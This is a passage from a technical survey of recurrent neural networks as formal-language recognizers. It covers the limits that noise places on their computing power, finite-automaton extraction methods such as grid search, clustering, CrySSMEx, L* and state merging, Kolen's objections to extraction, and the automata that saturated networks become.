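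The same reasoning applies to cycles. If repeating a symbol takes the automaton through m states and back to the first, the map for that symbol, applied m times, must have an attractor in each of the m regions.

The one-unit maps for parity show how much noise an attractor can withstand. The map σ(5(x − 0.5)) keeps a low value low forever if no single shift exceeds about 0.031. With a weight of 10, the limit rises to about 0.18.

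The theorem doesn't establish what kind of attractor a loop produces. Tino and colleagues saw only fixed points in their experiments. They also proved that if the network states for such a loop accumulate at a corner of the state space, large enough weights guarantee an attracting fixed point near that corner.

### The flaw in the corollary

Casey's article also contained a corollary that networks with noise in their states can perform only finite-state computations. Casey argued that a bounded, closed state space has room for only finitely many separate regions with nonempty interiors. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that this premise is false, because infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1 (1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on). They also found the argument circular, because it relied on the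 proof of the main theorem, which assumed that the network's language was regular.

In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey (1998) accepted that the original proof of the corollary was technically incorrect. It relied on what the theorem's proof established, which was more general than the theorem as stated. The note restates the theorem in that more general form and gives a new proof of the corollary.

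The conclusion still holds, and the sketch above suggests why. The intervals in the counterexample become arbitrarily short, but noise of size ε gives every region a width of at least about 2ε. With ε = 0.001, a single unit between 0 and 1 has room for about 500 regions, and two units have room for about 250,000. We can avoid the circularity by defining the regions without an automaton, putting two strings in the same group if they require the same answer whenever the same continuation is added to both. If the number of groups is finite, the language is regular.

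### Networks that are only probably right

Casey required every answer to be correct, which is impossible with Gaussian noise. Such noise has a small chance of being arbitrarily large, so the network can reach any region of its state space after any input. Maass and Orponen therefore required only that the network accept strings in the language with probability at least ½ + ρ, and other strings with probability at most ½ − ρ, for some fixed ρ above 0.

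A noisy recurrent network can recognize only regular languages, however small the noise is, even if it has unlimited computing time and real-valued weights with infinitely many digits. The proof assumes a bounded state space and a mild smoothness condition on the noise.

The proof works with probability distributions over states instead of individual states. If two strings require different answers after some continuation, the network's acceptance probabilities must differ by at least 2ρ at the end. Reading further symbols can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the distributions for the two strings must already have differed by a minimum amount before the continuation. Smooth noise blurs the distributions so much that only finitely many can differ from one another by this amount, and each of these acts like a state of a finite automaton.

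They also proved that for every regular language, there is a network that recognizes it without error as long as the noise stays within some bound η. Computing power therefore drops to the regular languages as soon as there is any noise of this kind, rather than declining gradually from Turing machines through context-free languages as noise increases. The amount of noise affects how many automaton states the network can keep apart.

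The typical distance that noise moves the state is a poor measure of how much it harms the computation. Maass and Orponen give the example of noise that moves an activation x to within ε of −x. This can be a large jump, but it seems less harmful than noise that spreads x over a range ten times as wide around its original value, because a later step can reverse the sign but can't undo the spread.

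### When large errors are possible

The guarantee for regular languages depends on the noise having a maximum size. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, studied Gaussian noise and other distributions that can occasionally move the state a long way. Under such noise, a recurrent network can recognize the strings of 0s and 1s that end with 0, but no network of any size can recognize the strings that begin with 0, even if its designer can choose the noise parameters.

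The reason is that at every step, whatever the current state, there is at least some probability c that the next state comes from one fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the past. This is called Doeblin's condition. Each step therefore has a chance of at least c of erasing the network's memory. After r further symbols, two different histories can change the probability of acceptance by at most

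(1 − c)^r

If r is large enough for this to be less than 2ρ, the last r symbols must determine the correct answer. Maass and Sontag proved that a language is recognizable exactly when some r exists for which the last r symbols determine membership, apart from finitely many short strings. Hammer and Tiño's definite memory machines recognize the same languages, which do not include parity. In a contracting network, the states themselves converge after different histories, whereas here the probability distributions over states do.

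The networks that Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained with Gaussian noise retained the first symbol of a string for a million steps. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns strings of every length and allows r to be enormous. For example, a unit can store one bit as −1 or 1 and return to exactly one of these values after each step. The bit flips if the noise exceeds the unit's margin, and the table shows how long the bit lasts.

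| Margin, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of a flip per step | Steps until the bit is only 75% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0013 | about 260 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | about 11,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | about 1.2 million |
| 6 | 0.000000001 | about 350 million |

With a margin of six standard deviations, the bit would still be about 99.9% reliable after a million steps with noise at every step. Bounded noise is a better model for a network running on a digital computer, because rounding errors have a maximum size. The Gaussian model is more relevant to analog hardware and biological neurons.

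### How far a noisy network can count

Noise affects counting much more than it affects a stored bit. An attractor protects a bit by pulling slightly displaced states back together. Blair and Bodén describe a counting network as relying on transient dynamics, while the state is still moving toward an attractor or away from a repelling point. The network stores the count as a small displacement from the attractor, so the pull that removes noise also erases the count.

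Suppose the state starts at a distance of 1 from the fixed point and each a multiplies this distance by 0.7. The distance is 0.0011 after 19 a's and 0.0008 after 20. If the noise has a size of 0.001, counts beyond about 19 are no longer distinguishable, since

ln 0.001 / ln 0.7 ≈ 19.4

Reading the b's can't recover the lost information, because each b amplifies the noise along with the count. If each b multiplies the distance by 1/0.7, an error of 0.001 before the first b grows to 0.88 after 19 b's, when the correct distance is 1.

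This estimate is generous. If noise shifts the state by up to 0.001 at every step, the errors during the a's can add up to 0.001/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.0033. The most easily confused counts are n and n + 2, which lie on the same side of the fixed point at distances that differ by 0.51 · 0.7^n. This difference exceeds twice the accumulated error only up to n = 12, so a network that must never confuse two counts can count only to about 12.

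The same rough calculation applies to the fractal encodings. The table gives the largest count or depth at which the relevant distance is still larger than the noise.

| Encoding | Factor per symbol | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating counter | 0.7 | 6 | 19 | 38 |
| Pollack's parenthesis recognizer | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Siegelmann and Sontag's stack | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

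Halving the noise raises the highest count the oscillating counter can reach by only about two. The stored bit gains far more, lasting about 350 million steps instead of about 260 when the noise falls from a third of its margin to a sixth.

A noisy network can still count by oscillation, but only up to a limit. A network that counts reliably up to 19 and rejects everything longer recognizes a finite set of strings, for which the smallest automaton has 40 states. If the noise falls to a millionth, the same network with the same weights can count to 38, and the smallest automaton then has 78 states. The two fixed points and their eigenvalues stay the same at both noise levels, and they explain why the limit is where it is.

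The theorems of Maass and Orponen and of Maass and Sontag assume a bounded state space, so they don't directly cover an LSTM's memory cell, which can grow without limit. But the cell's addition doesn't correct errors, so noise can still build up in its count over a long string.

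## Automaton extraction in the 1990s and Kolen's objections

The theorems on noise guarantee that every noisy network that reliably recognizes a language has a matching finite automaton, but they don't show how to find it. *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) presented a procedure for extracting an automaton from a trained network. Omlin and Giles (1996) studied how to choose among the automata this procedure can produce.

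### Extraction on a grid

The procedure treats each small region of the state space as one automaton state:

1. Divide the range of each state unit into q equal parts. With N units, this gives q^N regions.
2. Put the network in its starting state. The region that contains this state becomes the automaton's start state.
3. From there, feed the network each possible symbol and record the region it moves to. A new region becomes a new automaton state, and a known region just receives another transition.
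4. Do the same from every new region, always using the first network state found in it, until no new regions turn up.
5. Mark each automaton state as accepting or rejecting, according to the network's answer at that first state. Then merge the automaton states that give the same answers whatever follows.

Ten units with q = 2 already give 1,024 possible regions, but the search usually reaches only a small share of them.

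A single unit that computes parity shows how this works. The symbol 0 applies σ(5(x − 0.5)), the symbol 1 applies σ(−5(x − 0.5)), and the unit answers "odd" if x is above 0.5. It starts at 0.42. With q = 10, the search finds four regions:

| Region | First state found | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 (start) | 0.420 | 0.401, same region | 0.599, in 0.5–0.6 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.599 | 0.621, in 0.6–0.7 | 0.379, in 0.3–0.4 |
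| 0.6–0.7 | 0.621 | 0.647, same region | 0.353, in 0.3–0.4 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.379 | 0.353, same region | 0.647, in 0.6–0.7 |

The two regions below 0.5 behave alike, and so do the two above it, so the last step leaves the correct two-state automaton. With q = 2, the search finds the same automaton immediately. With q = 3, the states 0.420, 0.401 and 0.599 all fall in the middle third, so the automaton has a single state and gives the same answer to every string. The unit would leave the middle third after four 0s, but the search stops before that point because it follows a path only until the path returns to a known region.

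The extracted automaton therefore depends on q. Omlin and Giles start with q = 2 and increase it until the automaton classifies all the training strings correctly. Giles and colleagues also suggest extracting automata from several networks with several values of q, then choosing a small automaton that appears often.

Giles and colleagues tried this on a ten-state automaton that a program had generated at random and that they had not looked at. The program supplied the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order as training data, and three of four networks learned them. Extraction produced the same ten-state automaton from a network with ten state units at q = 2 and from a network with six at q = 2, 3 and 4. The other extracted automata were all different, and most had more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues correctly guessed that the recurring automaton was the one the program had generated.

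### Automata that outperform their networks

For Tomita's language 4 (strings without 000), Giles and colleagues extracted automata throughout the training of a network with four state units. The automata were small at first, then grew, then shrank. Once the network had learned the language, a larger q still produced more states before merging, but merging always left the correct four. Blair and Pollack's test for regularity similarly depends on whether the automaton stays the same or keeps growing as the grid gets finer.

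The extracted automaton was sometimes more accurate than the network. On the random ten-state language, the trained networks usually misclassified less than 1% of the 65,535 strings with up to 15 symbols, while the automaton made no errors on strings of any length. Giles and colleagues also found such cases among the Tomita languages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found more 25 years later, when they tested second-order networks on the same languages in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. However, Giles and colleagues note that a network that has learned its language well can also classify every test string correctly.

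An automaton can outperform the network it was extracted from because extraction removes state drift. The search restarts from the first state it found in a region, which is like resetting the network after every symbol.

An extracted automaton can perform the task correctly and still misdescribe the network. Tino and colleagues' two-unit network, for example, had stable points for only two of the four states in its automaton. An automaton that held all four states indefinitely would be right about the task and wrong about the network. Jacobsson's 2006 thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which includes his 2005 review of the field, distinguishes accuracy, or how well the automaton performs the task, from fidelity, or how well it reproduces the network's behavior, including its mistakes. Jacobsson compares a method that maximizes accuracy to a medical instrument that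 describes how the patient would be if healthy. Most of the early work aimed at accuracy, and Jacobsson found no study that had measured fidelity separately.

### Other ways to divide the state space

A grid does not account for where the states lie. Watrous and Kuhn instead split each unit's range into intervals of adjustable size. Zeng and colleagues grouped the observed states with k-means clustering, and other researchers used hierarchical clustering or self-organizing maps, which fit a small lattice of centers to the data. In a review, Jacobsson counted eight such techniques and found no study that compared them. Researchers still use clustering. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), Dave, Kifer and colleagues trained 3,600 networks and extracted 18,000 automata with k-means and self-organizing maps.

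Methods also differ in how they collect states. A search like that of Giles and colleagues tries every symbol from every region, so the automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol. Other methods record the network's states while it reads ordinary input. This avoids states that never occur in practice, but two states in the same region may move to different regions on the same symbol. The extracted automaton is then nondeterministic, unless the method discards the rarer transition or keeps both with their probabilities.

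### When nearby states move apart

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected that such conflicts can be a serious problem. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. The states in a region of the state space are grouped by closeness, but close states can lead to very different outputs for the same future inputs.

Kolen's example was a network with three tanh state units and no input. Its output is A when the first unit is below zero, and B otherwise. Kolen chose the weights directly, without training. He started the network from 1,000 states inside a ball of radius 0.01 and followed them all:

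| Steps | The 1,000 states | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stretched in one direction | B |
| 7 | on both sides of the output boundary for the first time | A and B |
| 10 | no longer recognizable as a ball | A |
| 17 | beginning to spread over a two-dimensional sheet | A and B |
| 50 | spread over the whole attractor | A and B |

The largest distance between two of the states grew exponentially until it reached the size of the attractor. This is sensitivity to initial conditions, one of the defining features of chaos. An extraction method that treated the original ball as a single automaton state could not predict the output seven steps later.

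Smaller regions only postpone the problem. The map x → 2x modulo 1 doubles small distances at every step, so two states 0.01 apart are far apart after about seven steps, and two states 0.0001 apart after about 13. Making the regions a hundred times smaller delays the problem by fewer than seven steps.

No finite partition can solve the problem completely. A deterministic automaton with finitely many states and no input must eventually revisit a state, and it then repeats the same sequence of outputs forever. A chaotic network's outputs typically never start repeating this way, so no such automaton can reproduce them. Kolen adds that an observer may be unable to tell whether a system is a small nondeterministic machine or a large deterministic one.

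### When the observer chooses the regions

Kolen's other objection comes from his work with Pollack on what they called the observers' paradox. They argued that the computational complexity of a physical system depends on how an observer divides its states into symbols.

An observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes r if the dot is in the right half of the circle and l if it is in the left half. The dot moves 40° between observations, and the right half runs from 0° to 180°. If the dot starts at 0°, it is on the right at 0°, 40°, 80°, 120° and 160°, then on the left at 200°, 240°, 280° and 320°, so the observer writes rrrrrllll repeatedly. If it starts at 30°, the observer writes rrrrlllll repeatedly.

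A second observer divides the circle into three 120° regions, r, c and l, so the same dot produces three of each symbol.

| Movement between observations | Two regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | r^5 l^4 or r^4 l^5 | r^3 c^3 l^3 |
| 20° | r^9 l^9 | r^6 c^6 l^6 |
| 10° | r^18 l^18 | r^12 c^12 l^12 |

At other speeds, a dot's runs can vary slightly in length from one turn to the next, but within any one turn their lengths never differ by more than one. Kolen collects the sequences for single turns from dots of every speed and treats them as a language. With two regions, the language consists of r^n l^n, r^n l^(n+1) and r^(n+1) l^n for every n, and it is context-free but not regular, for the same reason as a^n b^n. With three regions, the language is context-sensitive but not context-free, even though the dots move exactly as before. Kolen concludes that it is the researcher's bias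 that makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

(Kolen says that the three-region language cannot be context-free because it is a union of several languages that are not. That reason is insufficient, since such a union can be context-free. The conclusion is still correct, because a context-free grammar cannot keep three unbounded runs within one symbol of each other.)

### How far the objections reach

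The argument from diverging states does not affect a network that performs a finite-state computation robustly. By Casey's theorem, such a network has a separate closed region for each automaton state. Network states within one region may move apart, even chaotically, but they always lead to the same answers, so the last step of the extraction merges the grid cells they pass through. The regions are also some minimum distance apart, so no cell of a sufficiently fine grid contains points from two of them. Extraction can therefore succeed in principle, although nobody knows in advance how large q has to be.

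Many trained networks are not robust in this sense, and states can diverge without chaos. In a network that counts a^n b^n by oscillation, the b's push apart states that the a's brought close together, so any finite automaton extracted from it fails on large enough counts. Kolen's objection therefore applies to more networks than his chaotic example suggests, but an extracted automaton that keeps growing as the grid gets finer is a warning sign of the problem.

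The spinning wheel example is less relevant to trained networks. A single dot that moves 40° at a time produces a nine-symbol pattern that repeats forever, and a nine-state automaton reproduces it exactly, whether the observer uses two regions or three. The unlimited matching of r's and l's appears only when Kolen combines dots of every speed into a single language. Doing the same with recurrent networks would mean combining the outputs of many networks with different weights.

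A trained recognizer also has its own accept unit and threshold, which determine which strings it accepts, so the researcher is not free to choose another readout. The researcher still chooses how to partition the state space, but that choice can be tested. Any partition that reproduces all the network's answers leads to the same smallest automaton, as q = 2 and q = 10 did for the parity unit. The partition with q = 3 gave wrong answers and could be rejected. Jacobsson also reports Peter Tiňo's remark that Kolen's argument also depends on dividing continuous time into steps. The observer decides when to look at the continuously moving dot, whereas a recurrent network has fixed time steps.

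The observers' paradox remains a problem when a network's output is open to interpretation. A network that predicts the next symbol has one continuous activation per symbol, and the researcher must decide how high an activation counts as a prediction. Different thresholds can give different languages. The paradox also applies when researchers label clusters by eye without checking whether the labels predict the network's outputs.

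Kolen accepts extraction as an engineering method. If the goal is to obtain an automaton and then throw the network away, the network's dynamics may not matter. He compares this to linear programming, where some algorithms move along the edges of the set of possible solutions and others cut through its interior. A recurrent network can similarly move through a continuous space to reach a discrete machine. The successful guess of the ten-state automaton fits this description well. It shows that training and extraction together can find an unknown automaton, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

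### CrySSMEx

Jacobsson's review identifies four steps that almost all extraction methods share: dividing the state space, generating states, building a machine and minimizing it. Earlier methods carried out these steps separately, so the division of the state space took no account of what the network did next. Jacobsson's own algorithm, CrySSMEx, uses the machine extracted so far to decide where a finer division is needed. (The name stands for Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor, and Jacobsson suggests pronouncing it roughly like "Christmas".)

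The algorithm works from a record of the network's states and outputs on ordinary input. At first it treats the whole state space as a single region. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Count how often each region and input symbol lead to each output and each next region. This gives a machine with probabilities.
2. Look for regions where the output is uncertain. In each one, find the input symbol with the greatest uncertainty, and label the states that received this symbol by the output that followed. If a region's outputs are all certain but the next region is not, label its states by the next region instead.
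3. Split the region so that states with different labels are separated. The average of each labeled group serves as a center, and each state goes to the nearest center. Repeat this where necessary until the groups are completely separate.
4. Merge regions if nothing in the record distinguishes their future outputs, even if they are far apart in the state space.

The algorithm stops when every probability is 0 or 1. It has no equivalent of q and always gives the same result on the same record, but the user still has to define the output symbols.

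In a small example, the network predicts the next letter in a random sequence of the syllables ba, dii and guuu. The next consonant is unpredictable, so Jacobsson counts all consonants as the same output. The initial machine has one state. After an i, the network predicts another i half the time and a consonant half the time, an uncertainty of 1 bit. After a u, it predicts another u about two thirds of the time, an uncertainty of about 0.92 bits. CrySSMEx therefore first separates the states that precede the first i from those that precede the second. After three rounds, the machine is deterministic and has three states.

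Jacobsson also applied it to 100 simple recurrent networks that predicted a^n b^n correctly for n from 1 to 10. All 100 extracted machines had 11 states, the same as the number of counts from 0 to 10. Extraction with a regular grid needed at least 40 × 40 cells in the state space to match the networks, and it produced machines with between 25 and 70 states.

The 11-state machine describes the network only on the strings in the record. It doesn't show that the network is finite-state, because for any finite record there is a finite automaton that reproduces it. When Jacobsson included longer strings on which the networks made errors, the machines sometimes kept growing. With too few examples, the algorithm could also get stuck in a loop, splitting regions and merging them again.

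The method can handle large networks because it splits the state space only where the predictions require it. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a later version to a next-word predictor with 1,000 recurrent units. The record contained 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". After one round, the machine had five states, one for each class of word the network could predict. It wrongly allowed a sentence to end after "woman" inside the relative clause, which the network never did. The next round produced a machine with seven states.

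Jacobsson also tested CrySSMEx on a chaotic system, the map x → ax(1 − x), with an output that records whether x has risen, fallen or stayed the same. At a = 3.5, x cycles through four values and the output alternates between rising and falling, so two states are enough. For the chaotic values of a that he tested, the algorithm found no deterministic machine. Additional rounds usually let the machine predict further ahead, but the number of states grew exponentially, and so did the number of states per correctly predicted symbol. One would expect this growth from Kolen's argument about diverging states. At a = 4, small differences double on average at every step, so predicting one more symbol requires roughly twice as many regions.

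## Automaton extraction and saturated networks after 2017

By 2017 the recurrent networks in common use were LSTMs and GRUs with hundreds or thousands of state units, too many for the grids of the 1990s. Splitting each unit's range into just two intervals gives a 50-unit network 2^50 regions, about 10^15. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried such a grid with a limit of 1,000 seconds per network. No search finished within the limit, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

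### Clustering and the initial state

Wang and colleagues kept the second-order networks and the Tomita languages but replaced the grid with k-means, which grouped the recorded states into K clusters. For each cluster and symbol, they kept only the most frequent next cluster, then merged redundant states with a standard procedure.

They wanted to answer Kolen's objection, which they took to mean that extraction is sensitive to the network's initial state. For each language they trained ten networks, each with a different random initial state, and extracted an automaton from each for every K from 3 to 15. All 130 extractions succeeded for language 1, but only half did for language 3. The average was 75%.

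Of the 65 failures, 30 occurred because K was too small, not because of the initial state. The automata for language 3 needed six states, one more than the smallest correct automaton, because the training strings all had at least three symbols, so extraction could not succeed with K at 3, 4 or 5. Once K was large enough, accuracy was high and varied little between initial states. However, every network had learned the task from its own initial state, so the experiment doesn't show whether nearby states within one trained network move apart, which was Kolen's main concern.

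As in the 1990s, the extracted automaton could be more accurate than the network. After 40 epochs, a network for language 3 misclassified 1,037 of 100,000 200-symbol strings, while its automaton made no errors. For language 5, extraction succeeded only once the network had stopped making errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that some incorrect automata extracted from nine-unit networks did better than the networks themselves on long strings. This is weak evidence of the automata's quality, because almost all long strings lie outside the languages tested. Only about one in 17 million random 200-symbol strings avoids 000, as language 4 requires, so an automaton that rejected every string would do very well on that language.

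### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav wanted a method that does not fix the clusters in advance. They started from L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns a regular language from a teacher who answers two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

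L\* keeps a table of strings and endings. It treats two strings as leading to the same state unless appending some ending from the table to each gives different answers. When the table specifies a next state for every state and symbol, L\* proposes the resulting automaton. If it receives a counterexample, L\* adds an ending to the table that separates states it had wrongly merged.

Running the trained network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because the network can't be run on every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore use Omlin and Giles's search to build a second automaton from a partition of the network's state space, and compare it with the one from L\*. They run both automata on the same strings and pair each region of the partition with the L\* state reached after the same symbols.

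A conflict arises when one region is paired with two different L\* states. L\* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some continuation must be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. Weiss and colleagues append this continuation to the strings that reached the region and run the results through the network. If the L\* automaton misclassifies one of them, that string is a counterexample. If it classifies all of them as the network does, the region contains network states that behave differently, so the partition needs another split. The procedure also compares the network's classification with the automaton's at every state it visits, and any difference is a counterexample.

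### One round on a small language

For example, a network can update its state x with the two maps that generate the Cantor set. The symbol 0 applies x → x/3 and the symbol 1 applies x → x/3 + 2/3. The network starts at x = 0 and accepts a string if the final x is between 0.6 and 0.8. It therefore accepts strings that end in exactly one 1, such as 1, 01 and 1101.

L\* first queries the network on the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the network accepts only 1. L\* then builds an automaton with one rejecting and one accepting state, in which every 1 switches the state and every 0 leads to the rejecting state. This automaton accepts any string that ends in an odd number of 1s, so it classifies 1 and 11 correctly but 111 incorrectly.

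The partition starts with the whole interval as a single region. In each conflict below, the L\* automaton already gives the two strings different answers, so no continuation is needed to tell them apart.

| Regions | Conflicting strings | Network | L\* automaton | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty (x = 0) and 1 (x = 0.667) | reject, accept | reject, accept | split the region at 0.333 |
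| 2 | 1 (x = 0.667) and 11 (x = 0.889) | accept, reject | accept, reject | split the right region at 0.778 |
| 3 | 11 (x = 0.889) and 111 (x = 0.963) | reject, reject | reject, accept | give 111 to L\* |

The counterexample 111 leads L\* to add the ending 1 to its table. The network accepts 1 but rejects 111, so the empty string and 11 can no longer share a state. The new automaton has three states, for strings that end in zero, one, or at least two 1s. Each state matches one region, no conflicts remain, and the procedure stops.

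Real networks have too many dimensions for a single cut point. Weiss and colleagues separate the conflicting states with a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the states on either side. Each of these splits adds only one region, so the partition grows slowly. The first split instead cuts the space in two along each of the ten dimensions in which the conflicting states differ most, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, regions at once. This makes the procedure less likely to accept a tiny, incorrect automaton at the start. For the same reason, the user supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

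Every state in the final automaton corresponds to a real difference in the network's answers, so a large automaton is evidence of complicated behavior. A badly chosen grid, by contrast, can add states that don't correspond to any such difference. Even if the two automata agree, both may be wrong about the network's answers on strings that the search never tried.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

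The method extracted the correct automaton from GRUs trained on the seven Tomita languages, taking less than two seconds each time. Weiss and colleagues also tried it on 54 GRUs and LSTMs trained on random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. It finished with an automaton for exactly the target language in 36 cases. Most of the other extractions reached the 30-second limit, usually with an automaton that agreed with the network on more than 99% of strings. One stopped too early, with an automaton of only two states.

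The method also found errors that testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

However, the method could not describe what this network had learned instead. L\* built a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement timed out. L\* assumes that the teacher follows a regular language exactly, so scattered errors in the network make the automaton grow.

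For balanced parentheses mixed with letters, the extracted automata grew in a more orderly way, with each counterexample adding one level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. A finite automaton can handle only a limited depth, so this growth is what one would expect from a network that has learned to count. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted. With random sampling in place of the partition, L\* reached a depth of only two for a GRU and three for an LSTM.

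### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoid equivalence queries, which can require a lot of computation. Their method builds a tree from a modest set of strings, with a separate state for each prefix. The network classifies each prefix as accepted or rejected and produces a hidden state for it.

For the string 1010 in language 2, which consists of repetitions of 10, the tree is a chain of five states. The network accepts the empty string, 10 and 1010, and rejects 1 and 101. Merging the three accepting states, and then the two rejecting ones, turns the chain into a loop that accepts any number of repetitions.

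The method merges two states only if the network gives the same answer at both and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above 0.99. This test is so strict that in a network of 100 units whose activations are all −1 or 1, two vectors that differ in a single unit stay separate, because their cosine similarity is 0.98. Standard minimization then removes any remaining duplicates.

With 300 strings of ten symbols, this method recovered the correct automaton for Tomita's languages 1 to 6 from SRNs with 100 units. For language 7, it succeeded in three of five runs and averaged 99.6% accuracy, compared with 57% for k-means. The comparison does not include L\*, which can choose its own strings.

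The networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two epochs, but further training made extraction easier. For language 6, extraction from a network trained for 20 epochs needed far fewer strings than extraction from one trained for two. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall, although it sometimes jumped up again. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that growing weights push the units toward their limits of −1 and 1, so that redundant states move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks also merged states late in training, but they used ReLU units, which have no upper limit to saturate at.

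### Do hidden states match automaton states?

Clustering methods assume that the hidden states in one cluster correspond to the same automaton state. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, tested this on about 500 random regular languages. For each language, they trained a network and then a decoder that predicted the state of the smallest automaton for the language from the network's hidden state. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata got larger.

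Michalenko and colleagues then merged automaton states into "superstates", choosing at each step the merger that most improved the decoder's accuracy. Fewer categories always make guessing easier, so they compared the result with random mergers, which helped less. A few well-chosen mergers usually gave high accuracy. In one example, a network trained on a six-state automaton had overlapping hidden states for two automaton states that both process runs of the digits 4 to 6. They concluded that the networks had learned a coarser version of the automaton, which accepts some strings that the original rejects.

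This explanation is incomplete for a network that makes no errors. Any two states of the smallest automaton require different answers after some continuation of the input, so the network must represent them differently. If two states appear to overlap, either the network fails on some strings or the difference between the states is too small for the decoder to find.

Networks trained to higher accuracy support the original assumption better. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues examined 1,350 SRNs, LSTMs and GRUs trained on 59 languages in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023). They trained each network until it classified the validation strings perfectly for three epochs in a row, and kept the networks with at least 80% accuracy on new strings. A linear classifier (logistic regression) perfectly separated the recorded hidden states by automaton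 state in 91% of the networks.

Such a classifier needs to know the automaton states in advance, which extraction does not. Muškardin and colleagues therefore also clustered the hidden states without labels and measured how mixed each cluster was. If a share p_q of a cluster belongs to automaton state q, and the automaton has |Q| states, the cluster's ambiguity is

−Σ_q p_q log_|Q| p_q

This is 0 for a cluster that contains a single automaton state and 1 for one split evenly among all the automaton's states. With four states, a cluster split evenly between two of them scores 0.5.

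K-means with eight clusters per automaton state gave a perfect result in 58% of the networks. Ambiguity averaged 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. Mean shift was perfect in almost 99% of the networks with its best setting, but it sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 hidden states. Very small clusters tend to have low ambiguity, and a cluster with one member always has zero ambiguity. The k-means result is therefore more informative, and it suggests that networks often use several clusters for one automaton state.

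Kolen's random networks also had clusters, so clusters alone do not show that training produced them. Muškardin and colleagues followed an SRN, an LSTM and a GRU through training and found that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. At least in these three networks, training organized the hidden states by automaton state.

### Scaling the weights to infinity

Extraction describes one trained network at a time, whereas Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, asks what kind of machine each architecture becomes if its units act as switches. Merrill defines the saturated network by multiplying all of a network's weights and biases by a number N and letting N grow without limit. A sigmoid unit then outputs 0 or 1 and a tanh unit outputs −1 or 1, except where the weighted sum is exactly zero.

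A saturated SRN with k units has at most 2^k states, so it is a finite automaton. Merrill proved that saturated SRNs and GRUs recognize exactly the regular languages. In a saturated LSTM, each step either keeps or clears a memory cell's value and then adds −1, 0 or 1. Each cell is therefore a counter, and k cells can hold at most (2n + 1)^k combinations of values after n symbols. The finite-precision results described earlier gave the same division between bounded networks and counting networks.

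In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) ranked the architectures by memory, measured as the number of bits needed to record the saturated state after n symbols, and by whether a weighted automaton could compute that state. A weighted automaton is a finite automaton with a number on each transition. It multiplies the numbers along each path and adds up the products.

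| Saturated architecture | Memory | Can weighted automata compute the state? |
|---|---|---|
| SRN, GRU | constant | yes |
| QRNN | proportional to log n | yes |
| LSTM | proportional to log n | no |
| network with a stack | proportional to n | no |

The quasi-recurrent neural network, or QRNN, resembles an LSTM, but its gates depend only on the last few input symbols. It can count, but the count cannot influence what it does next. An LSTM can, for instance, count up on a's and down on b's but stop at zero. After i a's and j b's, its cell then holds i − j or 0, whichever is larger. Written as a table with a row for each i and a column for each j, these values are

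| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| i = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| i = 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No row of this infinite table is a linear combination of the rows above it. A weighted automaton with m states can produce at most m linearly independent rows, so no finite weighted automaton can compute this function.

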